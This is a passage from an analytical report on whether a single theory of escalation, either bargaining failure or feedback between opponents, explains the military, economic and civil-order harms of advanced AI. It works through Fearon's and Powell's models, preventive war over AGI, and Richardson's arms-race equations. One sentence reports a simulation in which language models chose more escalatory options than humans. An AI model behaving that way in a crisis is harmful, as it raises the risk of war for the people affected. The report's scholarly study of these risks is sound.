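# Does One Theory of Escalation Explain the Military, Economic and Civil-Order Harms of Advanced AI?

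## What escalation is and what one theory would have to explain

Escalation is the growth of a conflict, either in intensity or in the number of places, parties and means involved. Strategists developed most of the vocabulary during the Cold War, when they feared that a limited clash between the United States and the Soviet Union would end in nuclear war. The word now also covers trade disputes, riots and civil wars. Armed forces use advanced AI to detect threats and recommend responses, governments fight over access to the chips it runs on, and almost anyone can use it to fabricate a convincing video. Each of these could make some conflict worse. Whether preventing war, economic conflict and domestic unrest is one problem or three depends on whether they would do so for the same reason. Direct evidence about AI is recent and limited to a few observed cases and some simulations, so much has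 to be inferred from conflicts in which AI played no part.

### Kinds of escalation

Vertical escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity, as when an air force doubles its raids. Horizontal escalation is the spread of a conflict, as when a third country joins or a trade quarrel moves into cyberattacks. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch strategic studies centre HCSS, describes horizontal escalation as sidesteps into other places, times and domains. The two types overlap in practice. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research organisation RAND, counts the use of new types of weapon as vertical escalation and notes that a blockade of an enemy's homeland could fit several categories at once.

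The RAND definition is also narrower, since an increase in violence is escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. This explains how one side can escalate without knowing it. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles to attack an air-defence site in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the task, but Serb leaders saw the choice of weapon as a major escalation. But such thresholds are hard to locate in a market or a crowd, so defining escalation as plain growth is more convenient for comparing different harms.

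Because of that possibility, escalation is also divided by intention. In deliberate escalation, a party knows that its act will raise the stakes and goes ahead, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, a party acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory, as when United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950 and China entered the war. Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a false report. In August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives these three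 as the usual division in the literature on nuclear escalation.

### Onset and growth

Many studies cited as evidence about escalation measure only onset, the start of a conflict. A conflict may grow for reasons other than those that started it.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, point out that scholars know far more about how wars begin and end than about how they become large. They took annual battle deaths in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008 and divided each year's deaths by those of the year before:

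λ = deaths in the next year ÷ deaths in this year

A value above 1 means escalation, and a value below 1 means de-escalation. In civil wars, 44% of the values were exactly 1, partly because the dataset often spreads a multi-year total evenly over the years. Among the rest, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall of the same size. A model of war sizes without these swings did not produce wars as large as the real ones, so large wars get large by escalating. The factors that earlier work had associated with the onset of civil war correlated poorly with how severe the war became. The study is of limited use for AI because annual totals can't show how a crisis escalates within an afternoon, and the model describes how wars grow but doesn't explain why.

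Researchers usually study conflicts between states in two steps, as Miller describes in *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*. They first ask which pairs of states start a confrontation in a given year, and then which of those confrontations become severe. The second step can mislead because states that expect a disaster may avoid confrontation altogether, which makes the confrontations that do start an unusual sample. Some researchers therefore estimate both steps jointly.

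Similar work on conflict within countries finds different causes at different stages, though studies don't always find the same ones. Bartusevičius and Gleditsch (2019), in *A Two-Stage Approach to Civil Conflict*, separated the emergence of a political dispute from its turn to armed violence. Political inequality between groups was associated with the emergence of disputes but had no clear association with violence. Other features, such as refugee flows, predicted violence but not disputes. In contrast, *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (2021) associates political exclusion, a closely related cause, with the escalation of nonviolent separatist claims to war. The difference may arise because that study covers only separatist claims. In both studies, what counts as escalation depends on where the analyst puts the start, since the first shot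 escalates an existing dispute and also begins a war.

Economic shocks are a simpler example. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found that changes in export prices had no effect on new conflicts, but that rising prices weakly led to shorter and less deadly wars. Someone who read only the first result would conclude that prices have no bearing on escalation. Even that result is disputed, since *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak* (Ciccone, 2018) used the same dataset and found that price falls did spark civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa. Likewise, "AI will make wars more likely" and "AI will make wars worse" are different predictions that need separate evidence.

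### Three kinds of harm

Military harm is harm from armed force between states, or from crises that could lead to it. Suppose that two navies are shadowing each other in a disputed strait, and the software that combines sensor data aboard one destroyer falsely reports an incoming missile. The captain wants to save the ship and has perhaps two minutes to act. The captain of the opposing destroyer also wants to save their ship, and will see only any shots the first destroyer fires. Both governments want to avoid a war without looking weak. During those two minutes, only the officers at the scene can prevent escalation. After that, the governments have hours or days to decide what to do.

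Something close to this has happened without AI. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place, and, as *Dangerous Thresholds* recounts, the United States responded with air strikes. Other false alarms did not lead to attacks. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, chose not to report what turned out to be a false nuclear warning. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that few wars have begun without a decision by policymakers, and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high, as American officials did in 1962 after Soviet troops shot down a spy plane over Cuba. This record suggests that a false warning may well lead to shots, but that a war usually requires further decisions. SIPRI worries that AI will shorten the time available for those decisions, though this is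 an inference. The institute also cites a 2024 simulation in which large language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text) often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. That result is suggestive, but the simulation did not test a warship's software.

Economic harm here means harm from economic coercion between states or from a self-reinforcing market collapse. Suppose one large economy bans the sale of chip-making equipment to another to slow its work on AI. The other stops exporting a refined metal that its rival's factories need, and the rival responds by blacklisting more firms. Ministers and trade officials make these decisions while exporters complain. The officials want to protect a technological lead or to punish the other side for trying to keep one. Lawyers draft each move, the text is public, and weeks or months pass between moves. Either government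 could suspend its own order on any day, but each is deterred by the political damage of going first. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes American technology controls and China's response as already snowballing. Those measures have been observed, but the paper's suggestion that a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait is a forecast.

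A market collapse is also an economic harm, but it works differently. Falling prices force some holders to sell, and their sales push prices lower. Nobody is trying to hurt anybody, the collapse can be over in minutes, and an exchange can halt trading. Economic harm may therefore need two causal models even before it is compared with war or riots.

Civil-order harm is harm from riots, political violence, rebellion or repression within a country. For example, a fabricated video that appears to show police officers beating a boy to death could spread through a city in an afternoon and draw a crowd to a police station by evening. Some of the crowd would be angry, some frightened, and some there to loot. If the police used force, there would be real footage of real injuries by the next morning. The maker of the video may have wanted this outcome, or may have wanted attention. These events would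 unfold over hours and days. Police commanders can hold their officers back, local leaders can appeal for calm, and the companies that carry the video can remove it, but nobody can order the crowd home as a government can recall a ship. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recalls the confusion and disorder that followed a mistaken missile alert to mobile phones in Hawaii in 2018. That episode shows that a false message can unsettle a population, but it isn't evidence that a fabricated video would produce a riot.

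The vocabulary of escalation already fits crowds poorly. "An act that nobody in authority intended" is a clear enough phrase aboard a destroyer, where someone is in command, but it describes most of what a crowd does, because a crowd has nobody in authority.

### Theories, causal models and mechanisms

A house fire can illustrate the difference between a theory, a causal model and a mechanism. The theory of combustion, that fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, applies wherever fire breaks out. A causal model is a stated set of causes, the links between them and the direction of each link. A causal model of kitchen fires might include unattended pans and hotter oil, which raise the risk, and a working smoke alarm, which lowers the damage. A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. For example, the cook leaves the room, the oil heats until it ignites, and the flame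 reaches the curtain.

A general theory of escalation could be correct and still be of little use to anyone who has to prevent it. The theory of combustion, for example, applies to every fire in a house, but a cook can't work out from it how to put out a particular one. Water puts out burning paper but spreads the flames if the cook throws it on burning oil.

### What would count as one theory

This report uses three tests of its own to judge whether one theory explains military, economic and civil-order harm. The same mechanism must operate in all three kinds of harm. The same conditions must affect all three in the same direction. And the same remedy must work for all three.

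A theory can easily pass the mechanism test by being vague. "Each side reacts to the other" describes a naval crisis, a trade war and a riot, but it also describes a tennis match, which isn't escalation. The test is informative only if the theory specifies steps that could turn out to be missing in one of the cases.

The conditions test can be applied to the time available for decisions. Having less time plausibly makes the naval crisis more dangerous, because the captain cannot check the warning. It matters little for export bans that take months to draft. In the riot it could help or hurt, since a rapid official rebuttal might calm the crowd but a rapid police charge might inflame it. These are guesses about invented cases, but differing effects like these would count against a single theory.

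A theory can pass one test and fail another, as research on war probably shows. Clauset and colleagues could not distinguish the year-to-year swings of interstate wars from those of civil wars, as one would expect if the same process drove both. This support is weak, because they had only 97 such changes from 18 interstate wars, and different processes can produce the same statistical pattern. But the same condition, a war's size, works differently in the two kinds of war, since very large civil wars tended to cool down while very large interstate wars carried a persistent risk of growing further.

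The remedy test is the hardest, and probably too hard as it stands, because even military escalation has no single remedy. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, deterrence prevents deliberate escalation by convincing the opponent that escalating will not benefit them. Deterrence does not help against inadvertent escalation, where the opponent does not realise that an action is escalatory, so the remedy is to make thresholds clear. Accidents call for training, reliable equipment and firm rules on the use of force. These remedies can conflict, since measures to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and gestures meant to prevent misunderstanding may suggest a reluctance to fight. A fair remedy test has to compare similar cases, such as the false missile warning and the fabricated video, where checking a report before acting on it might help in both. It should not compare the missile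 warning with the export bans, which involve no false report.

### Three positions, and what depends on them

On the one-theory view, all three harms grow by the same process, and AI makes each worse by strengthening that process. The main candidates for the process are failed bargaining and feedback between opponents. Bargaining can fail, for instance, because one side cannot be trusted to keep a deal once it has grown stronger (a commitment problem). In feedback, each side's action leads the other to respond more strongly.

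On the separate-models view, each harm needs its own causal model because the three differ in their actors, causes and pace. What they share is, on this view, too general to guide prevention.

In the linked-models position, each harm also has its own model, but some causes appear in several models and one kind of harm can set off another. Most remedies are then specific to one harm, but some act on a shared cause or break a link between harms.

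The choice among these affects how an official or a funder would spend a fixed budget. If one theory holds, research on naval crises also helps explain riots, and the money can go wherever the common process is cheapest to interrupt. If each harm needs its own model, that same spending leaves two of the three harms untouched, and a remedy carried over from one to another may backfire. If a funder wrongly believes the models are separate, the budget would pay for three teams to solve the same problem.

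Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make the case for shared causes. They built separate models of how smaller wars could raise the risk of great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI systems, and looked for variables that recurred, such as the quality of the information available to decision-makers. Other things being equal, they argue, a variable that appears in several models deserves priority, because changing it would affect several risks at once. Of those risks, only great-power war overlaps with the three harms compared here, and they did not model how the risks interact. The condition that other things be equal also matters, because money is better spent on a narrow cause that a training course would fix than on a shared one that nobody knows how to change.

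## One theory: conflict as failed bargaining

Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so two opponents who could foresee the result of a fight would do better to agree to that result in advance. On this view, every war, strike or rebellion is a bargaining failure, a fight between parties who could both have gained from a settlement. Because bargaining failure covers so many kinds of conflict, it is a serious candidate for a single theory of military, economic and civil-order harm.

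The political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that most explanations of war only give reasons why a government might find fighting attractive, and don't explain why it failed to find a settlement it liked better. He accepted that some leaders are irrational and that others leave soldiers and citizens to suffer the harm of war. But he set those cases aside and asked how two rational governments that suffer the harm themselves could still go to war.

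### Why a deal should exist

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The war also causes losses of a to A and b to B, in the same units as the territory. On average, then, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets the rest.

A prefers the settlement if x > p − a

B prefers the settlement if 1 − x > 1 − p − b, which is the same as x < p + b

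Both sides therefore prefer any split between p − a and p + b to fighting. This bargaining range is a + b wide, so a deal exists whenever fighting would harm either side, and the range is wider the more destructive the war would be. If A grows stronger, p rises and the range moves in A's favour, but its width stays the same.

Fearon illustrates this with two people who can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. The fight is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30.

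The result needs three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither can enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they must be able to divide the stake. Fearon also treats each country as a single decision-maker, a simplification that is reasonable for a cabinet but much less so for a crowd.

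### Why deals fail anyway

One obstacle is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or exaggerate. Suppose p is 0.5 and A would lose 0.1 by fighting. A doesn't know whether B would lose 0.1 or 0.4 by fighting, and thinks the two equally likely. B will let A take up to 0.6 if its losses would be low and up to 0.9 if they would be high. A could ask for 0.6 and be sure of getting it. If it asks for 0.9, it gets 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.4 to it the other half, for an average of 0.65. So A asks for 0.9, and half the time this leads to a war that both would have avoided if A had known how much B would lose by fighting.

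B cannot solve this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. Fearon showed that in a game of this kind, such talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. His main historical example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and proof would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

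A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has secrets, because no higher authority can enforce their deal once one side has grown stronger. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded small islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press them for more.

A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. If the attacker wins with probability 0.7 whichever side attacks, then each side needs about 0.7 of the territory, less its cost of fighting, to prefer peace to attacking. No division satisfies both unless their costs add up to at least 0.4 of the territory's value. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since the governments of 1914 had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles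 to agreement worse.

Fearon also considered indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He found this the least convincing obstacle to a bargain, because governments can usually offer money or a concession on another issue. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem, which leaves only two basic obstacles. A war over a throne is a destructive lottery, so both sides would prefer to draw lots with the same odds. If they fight instead, it is because neither trusts the loser to accept the result.

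### A war that neither side misunderstands

A two-period example shows how a commitment problem can lead to war. One side is strong but declining, and the other is rising. They divide a stake of 1 in each period, but if they fight in the first period, the winner takes the whole stake in both. The declining side would win a war now with probability 0.7 and would lose 0.1 from the fighting, so fighting now is worth 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it.

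To keep the peace, the rising side can give up all of the first stake, which is worth 1. It would also like to promise a generous share of the second stake. But by then it will be stronger, and the declining side will get only what it could expect from a fight at that point, which is its chance of winning minus the 0.1 it would lose by fighting.

| Declining side's later chance of winning | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
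|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | War |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | A bargain exists |

In the first row, both sides would gain from a deal if they could enforce it. If the declining side received 0.7 in each period, it would get 1.4 in total, instead of 1.3 from war. If war reduces the rising side's total by 0.1 as well, that side would get 0.6 from the deal instead of 0.5. But in the second period the rising side could take everything, because its opponent would gain nothing by fighting. Both sides can see this from the start, so the declining side attacks while it still has the advantage. As Fearon points out, it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

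The result doesn't depend on the rising side taking everything. Suppose it kept only what it could expect from a later war, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The declining side would then get 1.2 in all and would still fight.

Powell generalised this reasoning. Peace fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus left after each side has received what it could secure by force. For two very patient countries that divide a stake in every period, he derives a simple condition. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake's value, and the rising side's chance of winning will soon increase by Δ, then the declining side attacks when

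Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, for example, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. This condition helps test a single theory because the required shift is sometimes absent.

### Rebels, gangs, strikers and voters

Barbara Walter's *Bargaining Failures and Civil War* (2009) applies the theory to civil wars. Commitment problems are often worse within countries than between them, because a peace deal usually requires rebels to give up their weapons while the government keeps its army. This puts the rebels in the position of the declining side in the example. A government may also fight one separatist group to protect its reputation, because a concession would encourage other groups.

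The duration of civil wars gives this account some support. According to Powell, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, whereas interstate wars from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. A lasting inability to trust a settlement can explain such long wars, but private information can't easily do so, because after a few years of fighting the two sides know each other well. However, this evidence is about duration, and the model doesn't imply that fighting will become more intense. A bargaining theorist could treat each increase in violence as a new failed bargain, but would then need a further model of what changed between bargains.

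Christopher Blattman's *Why We Fight* (2022) applies the theory to gangs and nations. Medellín's gangs have plenty of guns and grievances, but they mostly negotiate because open war is bad for business. Blattman lists five reasons why rivals still fight. Two of them, uncertainty and commitment problems, correspond to Fearon's two main obstacles. The others are leaders who don't suffer the consequences of war, intangible rewards such as vengeance or glory, and misperception. These additions make the account more realistic, but they bring back much of what Fearon set aside, so the wider theory is closer to a list of causes than to one mechanism.

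Economists had noticed the same puzzle in strikes. During a strike the firm loses output and the workers lose wages, so both would be better off agreeing on the first day to the terms they eventually accept. A union may hold out because it doesn't know how much the firm can afford, and the firm has an incentive to understate that amount. Powell notes that economists found it far from straightforward to work out in detail how private information explains such delays, though it had looked like an easy explanation.

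Trade disputes also fit the theory. Each government may use tariffs to find out how much economic damage the other will tolerate. Commitment problems matter when the traded good is a source of power, as when a government restricts exports of AI chips because it would not trust any promise about their later use.

The theory also extends to redistribution. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied elites who face a threat of revolution. The poor are powerful while crowds fill the capital, but the crowds will eventually go home. The elite can promise to tax itself and share the proceeds, but it has no reason to keep doing so once the threat has passed. The poor know this and may revolt while they can, unless the elite gives them something harder to take back, such as the vote. Powell found the same mechanism in this model, in Fearon's later account of long civil wars and in models of preventive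 war. In each, a group whose power is about to fall has no reason to believe its rival's promises.

This is the best evidence that the theory applies beyond war between states, and it suggests how AI could worsen civil unrest. If AI made many workers easy to replace, strikes would be much less effective. Workers would then find it hard to believe a promise to share the profits of automation, and might prefer confrontation now to dependence later. But this is an inference from the model, and a mathematical resemblance between a revolution and a preventive war doesn't show that this mechanism caused any particular revolution.

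### Preventive war over advanced AI

The military version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate every rival. If so, a country that saw its rival close to AGI would resemble the declining side with a later chance of 0.1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and consider it particularly plausible where the leading country cannot commit to not dominating the others.

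Nobody has observed a war of this kind, so the case for this explanation rests on the model and on wars without AI. Those wars partly support it. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war. But he finds it hard to argue that the preventive motive alone caused the war, since the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

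Analysts also disagree about whether AGI would be decisive. The main obstacle is nuclear weapons, because a country that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American lead in AI, predicts that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that he could be right but leaves the question open, because nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant. Fearon is sceptical. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), his essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence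 would struggle to overcome them. Delaney, who also applies Fearon's framework in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance that sole possession of superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage below 10%.

But a rival might attack because it believed the advantage was coming, even if it wasn't, so the risk of preventive war depends heavily on what governments expect. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, and collects reasons for and against that premise. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers would dismiss the idea as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely.

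They also doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons. In the worked example, when the declining side's later chance of winning is 0.1, it attacks because war at a cost of 0.1 is worth 1.3 and peace is worth at most 1.0. If the threat of nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war above 0.4, war is worth less than 1.0 and the preventive motive disappears.

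Rendall and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also think an AI race could make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. On the present evidence, a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme seems unlikely, but fear of a rival's AI could plausibly make governments less willing to compromise in a crisis that began over something else.

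AI could also create problems of private information. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments can count missiles and planes but cannot easily count or measure AI, so two sides might both expect to win. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when ambiguity about the technology encourages miscalculation.

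The two halves of the theory can imply opposite remedies. If opponents disagree about who is stronger, better information should help. But a preventive war requires them to agree that power is about to shift, so a country that proved how far ahead it was might provoke the attack it wanted to avoid. It is also uncertain whether AI would make war more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help to monitor arms-control agreements and let countries make binding promises, which would remove some causes of war.

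### Making restraint credible

The natural remedy for a promise that nobody believes is to make it believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the worked example with a later chance of 0.1, the declining side needs at least 0.3 of the second stake to prefer peace. The rising side would keep 0.7 if it honoured a promise to give up that share and 1.0 if it broke the promise. It would therefore do better to keep the promise if breaking it meant forfeiting a deposit worth more than 0.3.

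Patell and Guest discuss a similar escrow scheme. They consider it more promising than sacrifices that a country makes regardless of what it does later, because an aggressive government would willingly make those too, to gain time to develop a decisive advantage. Breaking a public promise at least carries a penalty, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments could do little to a country that had come to dominate them.

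Most of these measures face two difficulties. The gains from domination could be so large that no feasible deposit would outweigh them. A government's intentions can also change, so an adversary that believes the present administration may still worry about its successor, or about how so much power would affect the people who hold it.

A stronger approach would make domination impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to assist with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and outsiders would need proof that no secret system existed. Even a system that passed inspection might contribute to research with military uses or help build a successor without the same restrictions. Some proposals would enforce limits through the chips, but the hardware may take several years to develop.

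These objections are strongest when the adversary is certain of what is coming. In practice, it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it against them. To include such doubt in the example, suppose the declining side thinks its later chance will either fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.7. If it stays at 0.7, the declining side can count on 0.6 of the second stake. Peace is then better for that side than war as long as it thinks the fall is less likely than not. So restraint can work even if it doesn't completely convince the adversary, and several imperfect measures together might be enough. Patell and Guest claim only that the strategy deserves comparison with the alternatives, which is about as much as the argument supports.

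In the bargaining model, a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason not to rely on fear of disaster. Tan models a race to deploy AGI in which a failed system would ruin both sides, whichever of them had built it. Each side would suffer that loss whether it went first or second, so the loss cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and a larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race. This result depends on assuming that the race is already under way and that second place is worth almost nothing. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to race at all, and a large enough danger can sustain cooperation.

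Tan's remedies are liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the winner's prize. The agreement closely resembles the transfers in Fearon's model. It has the same weakness, because the winner would have to honour it just after becoming far more powerful than everyone else.

### Could a war refute the theory?

An analyst can attribute almost any war to bargaining failure afterwards, because governments always have secrets and no higher authority enforces their promises. Conditions that are always present cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. Fearon raised this objection and accepted it, but replied that the two mechanisms are foundations for more specific models, in which the outcome depends on things that vary, such as the size of a power shift or the losses a war would cause.

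Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that the rest is chance. If both sides can observe a danger, they can adjust their bargain to allow for it, so the cause of a war has to be something they could not observe. The theory therefore can't explain individual wars. A defender can accept this and still predict which circumstances make war more frequent, much as an insurer can predict the number of fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

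Evidence has already counted against some versions of the theory. Fearon reasoned that if private information about military strength often mattered, archives should show leaders concluding from an opponent's firmness that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance. Powell argues that if uncertainty had caused the Second World War in Europe, Britain should have been willing to satisfy Hitler once it understood his demands. Instead, the British government became readier to fight as his aims became clearer.

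A critic might complain that the theory survives such cases only by switching its explanation from private information to commitment problems. Defenders answer that the two explanations make different predictions. If uncertainty causes war, war should become less likely as the two sides learn about each other, but if commitment problems cause it, learning may make war more likely. Powell shares some of the critic's concern and warns that "commitment problem" will become a catch-all label unless a few mechanisms account for many cases. His condition about sudden shifts in power meets that standard, because researchers can look for wars without such a shift. But he also describes another route to war, in which a country attacks because deterring its enemy forever would cost more. Each added route lets the theory explain more wars, so fewer could count against it. Evidence can therefore refute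 the specific models, but probably not the general claim that war is a bargaining failure. Statistical work such as Cunningham and Lemke's, which examines whether the same conditions predict different kinds of conflict, tests the theory better than reinterpreting another case would.

### Accidents, crowds and markets

Accidents are the hardest military cases for the theory. A captain with two minutes to respond to a false missile warning isn't rejecting an offer from the other ship. Bargaining theory does apply to the decisions governments make after the first shots. The government whose ship fired knows that it was a mistake, but the other government may not believe its apology, since a deliberate attacker would also apologise. During the two minutes, however, the captain needs a way to check the warning, and improving the governments' ability to make promises wouldn't provide one.

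Leaderless crowds pose a different problem for the theory, because nobody can negotiate for them or make them keep a deal. Defenders can call that a commitment problem too, and for some protests the description is informative. A crowd that demands political reform will lose its power when it disperses, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, so the theory predicts that a guarantee will calm it better than a promise. The theory predicts much less about people who gather outside a police station because of a fabricated video. Their motives are mixed, there may be no stake that the police could divide with them, and saying that they "cannot commit" only repeats that they have no leader.

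A market collapse may involve no opponent. Each investor sells because others are selling, although all of them might prefer that everyone held on. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Powell reports that Fearon suggested coordination problems as a further approach to explaining costly conflict, but Powell considered them at best a weak explanation for war. As Fearon had noted in 1995, two governments that both wanted the peaceful outcome could talk to each other. Thousands of anonymous sellers can't do this, so anyone who wants the bargaining theory to cover market collapses has to add a mechanism that does little to explain war. The remedy also differs, because a trading halt requires no concession or promise from anyone.

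## One theory: escalation as feedback between opponents

The other candidate for a general theory explains escalation as feedback between opponents. One side acts, the other responds, and the response gives the first side a reason to do more, even if neither wants a bigger conflict. This fits two destroyers misreading each other, or police facing a crowd, better than bargaining theory, which starts from what the opponents want and explains why they can't agree. But feedback can also calm a conflict if each response is milder than the act that provoked it, so the theory is useful only if it identifies when responses will grow.

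### Ladders, stages and spirals

The most familiar image of escalation is the ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly show to an all-out nuclear exchange. The ladder helps planners list the options between doing nothing and destroying each other's cities, but it doesn't explain why opponents escalate. Real crises are also less orderly than the ladder suggests. James Johnson notes in his Modern War Institute article that governments can skip rungs or climb down, and that two opponents may be on different rungs. He adds that rivals have no shared understanding of where AI-enabled weapons belong on the ladder, so a government could use one without realising how far its opponent thinks it has escalated.

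Friedrich Glasl, an Austrian conflict researcher, described escalation in the early 1980s as a descent through nine stages. Two business partners might begin with hardened opinions, then stop talking, recruit allies, humiliate and threaten each other, and finally accept their own ruin to ruin the other. In the first three stages both can still win, in the middle three one wins at the other's expense, and in the last three both lose. Glasl's advice changes from mediation early on to forcible intervention near the end. So even if every conflict followed this path, no single remedy would work at every stage.

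The social psychologists Dean Pruitt and Sung Hee Kim explain in *Social Conflict* (2004) that escalation is hard to reverse because fighting changes the people and groups around it. Opponents come to see each other as less than human, groups choose more militant leaders, and neutral neighbours have to pick a side. A dispute about one issue becomes a dispute about the other side's character. These changes can outlast the original quarrel, so a concession that would have ended the conflict in its first week may achieve nothing a year later.

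The classic account of escalation between states is Robert Jervis's spiral model, from *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). It builds on the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a country takes to protect itself make others less safe. Each government knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too, so when the rival arms out of fear, the government mistakes the response for aggression.

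### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, had put this kind of process into equations decades earlier. He is also known for finding that wars become rarer as they become deadlier, a pattern that Aaron Clauset and Kristian Gleditsch discuss in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*. His model of an arms race has two countries with arms levels x and y:

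dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure restraint, such as the expense of existing arms. The constants g and h represent grievances, which make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

If country X adds one unit of arms, Y adds l/b units before its restraint balances its reaction. X then adds k/a units for each of those, so one full round turns one unit into kl/(ab) units. The race is stable if this ratio is less than 1, meaning that ab exceeds kl, because each round is then smaller than the last.

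Suppose both countries are alike, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 1. Their common level of arms, x, stops changing when kx − x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. If both start from zero, their arms grow as follows.

| Reaction (k = l) | Level at time 1 | At time 5 | At time 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 8.6 | Settles at 10 |
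| 1.1 | 1.05 | 6.5 | 64 | No limit |

At time 1, the races with reactions of 0.9 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart, though only the first will level off. An observer who waits for clear evidence of a runaway race may get it only after the opponents have built up their arms.

Small events also matter more when reactions are strong. Suppose the two countries have goodwill instead of grievances, so that g = h = −1, and each has a reaction of 1.1. If both have the same level of arms, that level falls when it starts below 10 and rises without limit when it starts above 10. A false alarm that pushed both countries from 9 to 11 would therefore turn a decline in arms into unlimited growth. With a reaction of 0.9, the effect of the same alarm would fade.

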